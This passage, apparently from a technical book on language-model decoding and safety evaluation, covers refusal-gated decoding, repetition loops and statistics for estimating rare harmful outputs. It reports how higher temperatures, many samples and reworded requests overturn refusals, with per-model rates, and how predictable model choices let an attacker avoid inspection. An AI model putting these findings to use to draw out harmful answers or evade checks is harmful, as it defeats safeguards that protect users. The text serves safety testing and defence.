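Sometimes most of a safety improvement comes from the decoder. In *DeepGuard*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained code-writing models to avoid security flaws and also changed how the models pick tokens. Before generation starts, *DeepGuard* computes a bias for every token in the vocabulary, favoring tokens that were more common in secure training examples. It adds this bias to the model's scores at each step. The table gives the results for Seed-Coder-8B. HumanEval is a general programming test.

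| Version | Code that is both secure and correct | HumanEval score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.8% | 77.4% |
| New weights with the bias | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| New weights without the bias | 61.5% | 79.6% |

Someone who loaded the new weights into an ordinary server would lose the entire security gain on this test without seeing an error message. But keeping the bias on for every request lowers the score on general programming. The security tests used a temperature of 0.1, so an operator who deploys at 0.7 would need to repeat them.

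People can weaken a model's refusals by changing its decoding settings, which is one reason for a provider to limit the values customers can choose.

### Refusal-gated decoding

Lowering the temperature makes refusals steadier but also makes stories and brainstorming less varied. Howard and colleagues propose a way to keep a high temperature for those tasks without losing refusals. Their method, *refusal-gated decoding*, works as follows:

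1. The model starts an answer with greedy decoding.
2. After each token, the software compares the text with a list of ways in which that model begins a refusal.
3. As soon as the text no longer fits any of them, the software discards it and samples a new answer from the original prompt at the chosen temperature.
4. If the text still fits when the greedy answer ends, the user receives that answer.

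A simpler version would generate a full greedy answer before deciding. That nearly doubles the waiting time for requests the model doesn't refuse. The gate adds only 2.2 to 4.3 percent to the wait, because one to three greedy tokens are usually enough to decide and the software reuses its computation for the prompt.

The experiments covered seven models and 2,650 prompts, about half of which should be answered, with ten samples per prompt at each temperature. At T = 2, ordinary sampling kept an average of 91.9 percent of the refusals that greedy decoding gave, and the gate kept 98.3 percent. Incoherent answers count as lost refusals here, so some of the loss was gibberish rather than compliance. The next table avoids that problem by giving the share of prompts refused under greedy decoding that received at least one coherent answer other than a refusal in ten samples.

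| Model | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | T = 2 with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% | 5.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B's 3.2 percent at T = 1 is far below the 23.6 percent in Larsen's experiment at the same temperature, even though Howard and colleagues drew twice as many samples. The two studies used different prompts and truncation, and Howard and colleagues counted only prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding. Larsen's figure includes borderline requests and partial answers, so it is a poor guide to how often sampling overturns a firm refusal.

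The gate mostly fails when a model refuses in unusual words. It missed 20 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's greedy refusals at T = 2 but only 2.5 percent of Llama's. A version that also uses the model's internal activity just before the answer begins catches some of the missed refusals and adds almost no delay.

Two alternatives, which judge the prompt instead of the answer, kept about as many refusals as the gate. But they switched to greedy decoding for up to 77 percent of the JailbreakBench prompts that a model would have answered, which loses the variety that the operator raised the temperature to get. The gate kept ordinary sampling for at least 98.1 percent of such prompts across all the benchmarks.

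The gate can only restore what greedy decoding would have done. If the greedy answer complies with a harmful request, the gate does nothing, and if the model wrongly refuses a harmless request, the gate makes that mistake more consistent. An operator who doesn't need temperatures near 2 may get enough protection by lowering the temperature, though refusals can still fail at T = 1, as the table shows.

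### Why the most probable text can be a bad answer

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer because it looks only one token ahead. Suppose the first token is A with a probability of 0.6 or B with a probability of 0.4. If ten equally likely answers start with A and only one starts with B, each A answer has a probability of 0.06, while the B answer has a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding picks A and misses the B answer.

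Finding a model's most probable output doesn't necessarily improve the result. In 2019, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne used an exact search to find the most probable output of a machine translation model. For more than half of the sentences, that output was empty. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it tends to shrink with every word. A good translation of 20 tokens with a geometric mean probability of 0.8 has a total probability of about 1.2 percent. If the model gives a 2 percent chance to stopping before the first word, the empty output is more probable than the good translation.

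Sampling from the same model would return that empty output only 2 percent of the time. The other 98 percent of samples would be longer translations, each individually improbable, and many of them may be good. Searching for the most probable output can turn a small error in the weights into one that users see constantly. Greedy decoding can do the same at a single step, as happens when a model gets stuck in a loop.

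### Repetition loops

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Each model answered every problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. An answer counted as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 words or tokens at least 20 times.

All nine models looped at low temperatures, and loops became rarer as the temperature rose. Smaller models looped more than larger ones of the same family. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen looped in 76 percent of its answers, and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37 percent. Harder problems generally made loops more likely. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 percent of its answers to the 20 hardest problems and 13 percent of its answers to the 20 easiest.

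OpenThinker3-1.5B is a *distilled* model, meaning that its developers trained it on a larger model's answers. Its overall looping rate under greedy decoding was 30 percent, compared with 4 percent for its teacher, QwQ-32B. A perfect copy would loop as rarely as its teacher, so the extra loops must come from what the student failed to learn. They closely fit the definition of unselected behavior, since the teacher's text contained few loops.

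Two of the student's answers show different kinds of loop. In one, the student had to sort pairs of letters into words and compute a probability. It kept restating that each word was a sorted pair and never moved on. The teacher, also using greedy decoding, made progress when it continued from the text just before the loop. In the other answer, the student made an error about divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same error several times.

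### How greedy decoding favors the easy step

The student may have kept restating a fact because the next step was hard to learn. Pipis and colleagues use a short proof to show how this can happen. Suppose training includes n equally common kinds of situation. In situation i, the teacher takes the correct next step, a_i, with probability 1 − p. With probability p, it takes an easy step, a_0, that works in any situation, such as restating a fact. The student can't tell the situations apart, so it has to use the same probabilities in all of them, q_0 for the easy step and q_i for each hard one.

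Training maximizes the average log-probability of what the teacher did:

L = p log q_0 + ((1 − p)/n) Σ log q_i, subject to q_0 + Σ q_i = 1.

At the maximum, the derivative of L is the same for every probability. If λ is its value, then

p/q_0 = λ and (1 − p)/(n q_i) = λ,

which gives q_0 = p/λ and q_i = (1 − p)/(nλ). These add up to 1/λ, so λ must be 1. The student therefore learns

q_0 = p and q_i = (1 − p)/n.

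With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the student gives the easy step a probability of 0.30 and each hard step 0.70/5 = 0.14. The teacher, which can identify the correct hard step, gives it 0.70. Under greedy decoding, the teacher always takes the correct step and the student always takes the easy one. If the easy step leads back to the same point, the student never leaves that point. Greedy decoding picks the easy step whenever p > (1 − p)/n, which for p = 0.3 happens when the student can't distinguish between three or more hard steps.

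Raising the temperature breaks the student out of the loop but can't supply the knowledge it lacks. The table shows the student's learned probabilities after applying different temperatures.

| T | Easy step | Correct hard step |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% |
| 2 | 23% | 15% |

As T grows without limit, the probability of the correct step approaches one in six. At every temperature above 0, when the student tries a hard step, it picks the correct one only a fifth of the time.

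The proof covers an extreme case, where the student can't distinguish the hard steps at all. To see whether a real network behaves similarly, Pipis and colleagues trained a transformer with about 85 million parameters to find its way through small graphs. Five paths led from a junction, and only one reached the goal. At each point in the training examples, the walk moved toward the goal with probability 0.7 or went back to the start with probability 0.3. With greedy decoding, the trained network mostly moved back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5 percent of tests, compared with the 20 percent expected from picking a path at random. Higher temperatures raised its success rate to about 20 percent. When the paths were shorter and the right one was easier to learn, the loops almost disappeared.

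### Mistakes that repeat themselves

Loops can also arise when the model has learned the task almost perfectly. In a second experiment, the training examples showed random choices among the five paths, with a return to the start after each wrong choice. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.20. The trained network came close, with errors of around 0.05, but it tended to make the same errors each time it returned to the junction. With greedy decoding, even a slight preference for one path sent it down that path repeatedly. On average, it visited its most probable path about 12 times, and it reached the goal in only 44 percent of tests.

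The network's preference seems to come at least partly from its weights, and not only from copying its own earlier choices. Its second-ranked path, which greedy decoding doesn't choose, also stayed the same on 60 percent of consecutive visits. The preference resembles the student's repeated error about divisibility.

Raising the temperature worked much better here. At every temperature above 0 in the test, accuracy rose to about 99 percent, and at T = 1 the network's answers were as short as a perfect learner's. Temperature helped less in a version of the first experiment whose training examples sometimes included wrong paths. At T = 1, the network reached the goal in 72 percent of tests, and its answers were 2.7 times as long as those of a perfect learner, which reached the goal in nearly all tests. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap when learning errors are large.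 The real models fit this description, since OpenThinker3's answers remained longer than its teacher's even at temperatures where it had almost stopped looping.

(These graph results come from a corrected version of the paper. An error in how the software handled padding had affected the original ones, but not the tests on real models.)

A loop can get stronger once it starts, because in real models, confidence in the next token rises as the same text repeats. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this by adding endless loops to one in 1,000 training examples. The network behaved normally at first, but after a few repetitions, the probability of another rose toward 1. A moderate temperature may prevent a loop more easily than it can end one.

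Many programs can also penalize repetition. Howard and colleagues used Qwen3.5's recommended presence penalty of 1.5, which subtracts 1.5 from the score of every token that has already appeared. At T = 1, this divides a used token's odds relative to an unused one by about 4.5. Such a penalty can break a loop, but it also discourages necessary repetition, such as reusing a variable name in code. Changing the training can be a more precise fix. In the second graph experiment, training examples that slightly favored untried paths removed the loops even under greedy decoding.

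### Asking a model to choose at random

Some tasks require a model to choose at random, such as picking a winner, assigning people to groups or varying where the correct answer appears in a quiz. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found no temperature setting that made such choices fair.

Researchers asked models to draw a value from a stated distribution, such as a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability, and repeated each request about 1,000 times in separate conversations. The models often explained the distribution correctly but favored certain values, such as 7. With Qwen3 models, the researchers varied temperature from 0 to 2, top-p from 0.1 to 1 and top-k from 10 to unlimited, one at a time. At every setting, the results failed statistical tests for a match with the stated distribution. Temperatures from 2.5 to 10 didn't fix this, and the models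 increasingly failed to give a readable answer.

Raising the temperature weakens a model's strong preference but may not remove it. When OLMo3-7B-Think had to give a digit immediately, without reasoning first, it put 69 percent of its probability on 3 and 0.02 percent on 1. At a temperature of 2, 3 would still be about 59 times as likely as 1, and even at 10 it would be more than twice as likely. The base model gave 3 only 13 percent and 1 about 6 percent, so later training probably sharpened the preference, although it is unlikely that anyone rewarded the model for preferring 3.

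Predictable choices can be a security risk. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't predict the choice. If the choice were truly random, an attacker would avoid inspection 75 percent of the time. An attacker who learned the patterns in the models' choices would avoid it 96.6 to 99.9 percent of the time.

The remedy is to draw the random number outside the model. When a prompt included a random number between 0 and 1, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters could use it to pick a digit fairly. Letting a model write code to generate the number also worked, but only if the code used a new seed on each run. In one setup, the code environment seems to have reset the seed each time, so every run gave the same answer. For a simple choice, ordinary software can make the draw and give the model only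 the result.

### Running and reading a settings sweep

A sweep runs the same prompts at several settings and compares the answers. The prompts should include ordinary requests, hard problems that need long answers, requests the model ought to refuse, and harmless requests that look dangerous. A sweep would miss most loops if it used only easy questions, and most unstable refusals if it used only clearly harmful requests.

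A reasonable plan for an open model might use 300 prompts, ten answers to each and these seven settings:

- the developer's recommended settings
- the settings used for training rollouts
- the recommended truncation at T = 0, 0.3, 1 and 1.5
- T = 1 with no truncation

This produces 21,000 answers. Every setting must have the same number of answers per prompt, because more answers give more chances to see a change. The length limit should match the one in deployment, since a low limit can cut off a loop before anyone recognizes it.

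For each setting, the team should record accuracy, answer length, the share of answers with loops or stray characters, and how many of the ten answers to each prompt were refusals. The same judge model should grade every answer, and people should check a sample of its labels, especially for prompts whose answers received different labels. Having the judge grade some answers twice shows how much of the variation comes from the judge.

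| Pattern in the results | Likely reason | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Stray words increase with temperature and disappear with truncation | The sampler is reaching the tail | Keep truncation, or lower T |
| Loops disappear as temperature rises, and answers become short | Small errors that greedy decoding repeats | The lowest T without loops |
| Loops disappear, but answers stay long or often wrong | The model hasn't learned a necessary step | A moderate T for now, then better training or a larger model |
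| The average refusal rate stays level, but answers to single prompts vary | Borderline requests | A lower T or a refusal gate, and a clearer rule in training |
| A preference hardly changes at any usable setting | The weights strongly favor it | A change to the prompt, the training or the surrounding software |

If high temperatures weaken refusals and low ones cause loops, the team should look for a range in between that avoids both problems. If there is no such range, it can add a refusal gate or use different settings for different tasks, such as a higher temperature for stories than for medical questions.

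The setting with the best score in a sweep may have scored highest partly by chance, especially if several settings have similar scores. Before deployment, the team should compare it with the current setting on new prompts, using the same software as the live service. A sweep of this size will miss very rare behavior, so a clean result only rules out common problems.

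## Estimating how often a rare behavior will occur

Suppose a team runs its model 3,000 times and sees no stray characters. This result can rule out only some values of the *behavior probability* p, the chance that one run of a fixed deployed policy shows a given behavior. As in the first section, the chance of at least one sighting in N independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

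By the *rule of three*, if a behavior never appears in N runs, 3/N is a 95 percent upper limit on its rate. After 3,000 runs without the behavior, the rate could still be as high as 0.1 percent, or 1,000 events in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take 3 million runs without the behavior.

Once the behavior has appeared, the precision of the estimated rate depends mostly on the number of occurrences. With k occurrences, the standard error is roughly the estimate divided by √k. Ten occurrences in 10,000 runs give an estimate of 0.1 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.05 to 0.18 percent.

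Tests can also miss rare failures in reinforcement learning. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stay upright in fewer than 300,000 episodes. The trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a test of 300,000 episodes would have had about a 7 percent chance of showing no falls.

### Dividing runs between prompts

The rule of three assumes the test runs are independent and resemble deployment. Ten answers to the same prompt are not independent evidence about other prompts. Suppose a behavior appears in 10 percent of the answers to 1 percent of prompts and never elsewhere, so its overall rate is 0.1 percent. The table shows three ways to use 3,000 runs to look for it.

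| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Standard error (percentage points) | Chance of seeing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.06 | 5% |
| 300 | 10 | 0.08 | 14% |
| 30 | 100 | 0.19 | 74% |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula. Let x be the behavior probability on one prompt, n the number of prompts and K the number of runs per prompt. For a behavior that a run either shows or doesn't,

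variance of the estimated rate = ( Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)]/K ) / n.

Var(x) is the variation between prompts, and E[x(1 − x)] is the average variation between runs of the same prompt. Running each prompt more times reduces only the second term's contribution. In Miller's example, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E[x(1 − x)] is 1/6. Compared with one run per prompt, two runs cut the variance of the estimate by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

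For a fixed number of runs, then, one run on each of many prompts gives the best estimate of the overall rate. Repeats make sense when good prompts are expensive. If a new prompt costs c times as much as a run, the most efficient number of runs per prompt is

K = √( c × E[x(1 − x)] / Var(x) ).

With c at 50, this comes to 10 in Miller's example. A team won't know the two variances in advance, but it can estimate them from a pilot with several runs per prompt. Run-to-run noise adds to the variance of the prompt averages, so the team has to subtract the average within-prompt variance, divided by K. Repeated runs are also the only way to find behavior that comes and goes on a single prompt, such as Larsen's unstable refusals.

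Prompts can also be related. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if every question were independent. Sets of translations or paraphrases and repeated runs need the same correction.

Safety tests are often too small even without that problem. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the usual datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95 percent interval for its success rate runs from 42 to 58 percent, and that interval applies only to new prompts from the same source.

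### Why lowering the temperature doesn't help

Miller advises lowering the temperature only to study the model at that lower temperature, not to get narrower error bars, even though most of the variation between runs disappears at temperature 0.

If a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions, the variance between questions is 1/12 at T = 1. At T = 0, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0, which raises the variance between questions to 1/4. That equals the total variance of a single run per question at T = 1, but repeating runs at T = 0 doesn't reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. For example, if the chances are spread evenly between one third and 1, the expected score is 67 percent at T = 1 and 75 percent at T = 0.

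The error is more serious when the behavior is rare. If every prompt has a 1 percent chance of producing a stray word at T = 1, greedy decoding may never produce one. The measured rate would then be zero in every run.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) compared greedy answers with repeated samples on 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. The table gives the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

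| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 answers at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe under greedy decoding, and neither result gives any hint of how they differ after thousands of samples.

If the behavior depends on a single token, such as a yes or a no, the software can remove the noise without changing the temperature by recording the model's probability for that token instead of sampling a token. Miller recommends this wherever the test allows it.

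### Reweighting runs from another temperature

A team that has tested at one temperature may want to know the rate at another. If it logged the probability of every token, it can reuse its runs through importance sampling, the method described earlier for off-policy training and news recommendations. Suppose the runs y_1 to y_N come from temperature a. The estimated rate at temperature b is

(1/N) Σ w(y_i) h(y_i), with w(y) = P_b(y) / P_a(y),

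where h(y) is 1 if the run shows the behavior and 0 otherwise. P_a(y) and P_b(y) are the probabilities of the whole text at the two temperatures. Each is a product over tokens, so w(y) is a product of one ratio per token.

Reweighting samples works well for a single token. In the three-token example from the first section, token C has a probability of 1 percent at T = 1 and 3.9 percent at T = 1.5. When samples drawn at T = 1 are used to estimate frequencies at T = 1.5, each C therefore gets a weight of 3.9 and each A a weight of 0.88.

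The ratios multiply across tokens. If every position in a text had this distribution, a typical 100-token run at T = 1 would have a weight of about 0.01. The true average of the weights is always 1, so a few extremely rare runs must have enormous weights. A sample of ordinary size will contain none of them, so the estimate usually comes out far too low.

A common measure of the lost precision is the *effective number of runs*, N divided by the average of w². It is roughly the number of direct runs that would give the same precision. The table starts from 10,000 runs at T = 1.

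| Tokens per run | Effective runs for T = 1.1 | Effective runs for T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,400 | 2,100 |
| 50 | 7,300 | 4 |
| 100 | 5,300 | Less than 1 |
| 1,000 | 17 | Less than 1 |

Real text has many positions where one token has nearly all the probability, which slows the decline, but answers also run to thousands of tokens. Reweighting is therefore useful for small changes in temperature or short outputs. It also works when the opening of an answer determines whether the behavior occurs. For example, if the first four tokens determine whether the model refuses, the team can leave the later ratios out of the weight, because they average to 1 and only add noise.

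As in training, reweighting can't make up for tokens that truncation excluded from the runs. Reweighting can use untruncated runs to estimate how often a behavior occurs under truncation, but it discards every run that contains a token truncation would exclude.

### Sampling from a steered model

The runs can come from a different model. Angell and colleagues sample from an altered model that misbehaves often, then use the same importance weighting to estimate how often the original would have misbehaved.

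The altered model is the original with *steering* applied. Steering takes the model's average internal activations over unsafe examples, subtracts the average over safe ones, and adds the difference to the activations while the model writes. Two adjustments keep the importance weights from becoming extreme. The original model takes over after a set number of tokens, so the ratio between the two models' probabilities is exactly 1 for every later token. Some of the original model's probabilities can also be blended into each steered step, which guarantees that the altered model can still produce every answer the original could, as importance sampling requires. A search on a tenth of the requests sets the steering strength, the blend and the switching point.

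For the harmful requests above, estimates from 1,000 steered samples generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary ones. Across all their tests, Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate rates around one in 10,000. But their comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so the smallest estimates, some below one in a billion, were not checked directly.

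The researchers also used the method to measure how much wording matters. The language model Grok-3 rewrote 309 of the requests 25 times each, and the rewrites were not attempts to break the safety training. Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million for the original wording and 19 percent for the worst rewrite. The 19 percent figure is the highest of 25 estimates, so it probably overstates the effect somewhat, but ordinary sampling quickly found harmful answers for the rewrites with the highest estimates. A rate measured on one wording is a poor guide to the rate on the next user's wording, which is another reason to spread runs across more prompts.

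Steering needs access to the model's weights, so an outside tester can't apply it to a model available only through an API. Angell and colleagues also ran tests only with single questions, on models that don't write out their reasoning.

### How faithful the samplers are

Importance sampling works well only if the altered model misbehaves in the same ways as the original. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to check this. They drew 50 million answers from Qwen3.5-0.8B to each of 20 user prompts, one billion in all, at T = 1 without truncation. Each answer had at most 50 tokens. They then used simple text searches to label every answer for seven behaviors, including profanity, Chinese characters and mentions of goblins.

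Each of the benchmark's 21 tasks pairs one prompt with one behavior, and the behaviors occur at rates from about 10^−5 to 10^−1. The rates again vary widely between prompts. The model mentioned goblins in one in 42,000 answers when a user asked what "get sandbagged" means, and in one in 1,300 when a user asked about video game characters.

A sampler passes the first test if at least 10 percent of its answers show the behavior. Xun and colleagues then compare those answers with genuine examples using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. *Forward KL*, which they cap at 50, is high if the sampler misses kinds of behavior that the original model produces. *Reverse KL* is high if the sampler produces examples that the original model would almost never write. The table shows three samplers for profanity in answers to the "get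 sandbagged" question, where the true rate is about one in 18,000.

| Sampler | Model runs to build it | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned on genuine examples | 3.7 million | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Best of many system prompts | 19,000 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Steered model | 33,000 | 50.0 | 47.3 |

A reverse KL of 25 means that a typical example from the sampler is about 70 billion times as likely under the sampler as it is among the original model's profane answers. The steered model's sample was mostly gibberish containing a swear word.

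No method was faithful with only a small number of runs. Prompting and steering stopped improving after about 100,000 runs. Fine-tuning caught up with them only after about a million, and more elaborate training methods from earlier papers did no better overall. Fine-tuning has little point here for anyone who only wants the rate, because the 3.7 million runs in the table would contain about 200 genuine examples, enough to estimate the rate with a relative standard error of about 7 percent.

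Angell and colleagues may have had better results with steering because refusal is an easier case. It depends largely on the start of an answer, and earlier research had found a single direction in the activations that controls it. There is probably no such direction for mentioning goblins. Xun and colleagues did confirm one part of the method, since switching to the original model partway through an answer lowered both kinds of KL for every sampler they tried it on.

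The benchmark uses a very small model and short answers, but the methods did no better in its larger tests. Prompting and steering also had high KL on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. Every method did worse on two behaviors that needed a language model as grader and had answers of up to 2,048 tokens. KL adds up over the tokens of an answer, which is also why temperature weights fail on long outputs.

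### Searching for the situations that cause failures

Sometimes a rare behavior depends mainly on the situation and not on the sampler's random draws, so a tester can look for dangerous situations instead of unusual answers.

Earlier versions of the humanoid agent had fallen much more often than the finished one, and often from similar starting positions. Uesato and colleagues trained a network on records of those versions to predict the chance of a fall, given the starting position and the stage of training. The network also received the noise level, because some agents explore with added noise during training. Testers then started the finished agent mostly from positions with a high predicted risk.

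The median number of episodes needed to find a fall dropped from 110,000 to 33, and the median needed to find a crash in a driving simulator dropped from 1,000 to 5.

To estimate a failure rate from such a search, the tester has to weight the results. If f(x) is the predicted risk in situation x, Uesato and colleagues accept each randomly drawn situation with probability √f(x) and weight any failure there in proportion to 1/√f(x). With perfect predictions, this minimizes the variance of the estimate. Getting within a factor of three of the true rate, with 95 percent confidence, took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, and 750 instead of 11,000 for driving.

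The network may give a risk near zero to a kind of failure that earlier versions never had. The tester will then rarely try the situations that cause it, and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running an ordinary random test and using its estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a similar problem in transformers with one to four layers. Decoding was greedy, so all the randomness came from the prompt. Wu and Hilton used more than 4 billion runs to measure how often a random prompt made a particular token the model's top choice. These rates ranged from 10^−9 to 10^−5. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to find more than a tiny fraction of these events.

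One approach steers the random prompts toward the target token and reweights the results. Another, which doesn't search for examples of the behavior, splits each run's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real runs into about 4 billion artificial ones.

Both approaches beat random sampling, and the reweighted search did best. However, a search doesn't help if no one can find an example of the behavior. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash, where the probability of a chosen output is easy to work out but finding an input that produces it is practically impossible. A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), proposes another method that works on activations and finds that the ranking of methods depends on how one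 counts the computation they use. Neither kind of method is ready for ordinary deployment tests, because Wu and Hilton covered only single tokens and artificial prompts, and a provider can block a single dangerous token.

### Forecasting beyond the test

All these methods estimate rates on prompts that someone can test or simulate. A large service receives far more prompts, and some will be riskier than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how much riskier those prompts will be.

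They start with the behavior probability of each test prompt, which they call its *elicitation probability*. A prompt that produced only refusals may still have a probability of one in 10,000, and that number contains much more information than "no failure seen." They convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores approximately follow

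log(share of prompts with a score above ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To predict the score of the riskiest prompt among n, they then set the share to 1/n and solve for ψ.

In practice, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 10^−4 probability of producing the behavior, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10^−3 probability. Each step then multiplies the exponent by three quarters, so the forecast is 10^−2.25, or about 0.6 percent, for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and about 2 percent for the riskiest in 100,000.

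The riskiest prompt isn't the only concern. If each of n prompts gets one answer, the chance that at least one answer shows the behavior is

1 − Π(1 − p_i),

where the product runs over all n prompts. With 100,000 prompts at one in 100,000 each, this is 63 percent, even though no single prompt is dangerous. To forecast it, Jones and colleagues draw probabilities from the measured distribution and use the fitted line for its upper end.

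Most of the tests asked 2024 Claude models for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The method used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the risk from the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Because 72 percent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten, a minority must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer, made from 1,000 prompts, had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

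Most of these tests used one fixed sentence as the harmful answer, because a sentence's probability can be computed without sampling. Real harmful answers take many forms. A smaller experiment used repeated sampling and counted any answer containing a key word. Its forecasts of whether the riskiest prompt would produce such an answer more than half the time were right in 75 percent of cases.

The method can go wrong in several ways. Ten prompts determine the line, so a different test set can give a quite different forecast. The test may also be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the line holds. Deployment prompts have to come from the same source as the test prompts, which isn't true if attackers adapt or a new group of users arrives. Changing the temperature or truncation would change the elicitation probabilities, so the operator would need a new forecast. Jones and colleagues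 checked deployments up to three orders of magnitude larger than the test. A forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion would extend the line over six orders of magnitude, twice as far as anyone has checked it.

### Errors in the grader

Every estimate in this section depends on a grader that decides whether an answer shows the behavior. When a text search isn't enough, the grader is usually another language model. In Tamba's study of the Japanese safety-testing tool, described earlier, verdicts changed between identical runs, and a few still changed under greedy decoding. The study's 690 grading calls covered two providers and three sizes of model, so the problem isn't limited to one grader. Tamba recommends reporting how much the grader's verdicts vary between identical runs alongside the safety score.

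In *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, Messina and Scotta propose expressing the randomness that remains at T = 0 as a *background temperature*. This is the temperature at which an ideal, perfectly repeatable system would vary as much as the real one does at a nominal temperature of 0.

It is reasonable to lower the grader's temperature, but not the tested model's, because users never see the grader's output. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites tests in which graders repeated their verdicts more than 95 percent of the time at T = 0 but as little as 70 percent at T = 1. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, found that a sampling temperature of 0.7 accounted for 38 to 100 percent of the variation between repeated grades. However, the graders' average severity hardly changed with temperature. A grader that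 is too harsh stays too harsh at T = 0, and averaging its repeated grades reduces random variation without correcting the harshness.

For rare behavior, a small steady error can swamp the result. Let θ be the true rate, q1 the share of real cases that the grader flags, and q0 the share of clean answers that it passes. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the share of answers flagged is

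q1 θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ).

If the behavior's true rate θ is 0.1 percent, and the grader correctly labels 90 percent of answers that show the behavior (q1) and 99 percent of answers that don't (q0), it flags 1.09 percent of all answers. That is about eleven times the true rate, and only about one in twelve flagged answers shows the behavior.

The same arithmetic applies to Angell and colleagues' table, which is based on 10,000 answers per request. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63 percent of requests, even if every answer were harmless. Their grader probably made this mistake less often, because only 17.9 percent of Olmo-3-7B's requests had any flagged answer, but false alarms could still account for part of each figure in the table.

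Solving the equation for θ gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (flagged share + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating q0 and q1 from human-labeled answers and including the uncertainty in those estimates in the error bars. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero.

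When a behavior is rare, a small error in q0 can make the estimated rate very wrong, even with a good grader. In the example, a team that estimated q0 as 98.9 percent instead of 99.0 would get a negative rate, and an estimate of 99.1 percent would give 0.21 percent, twice the true rate. Estimating q0 with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 10,000 clean answers with human labels.

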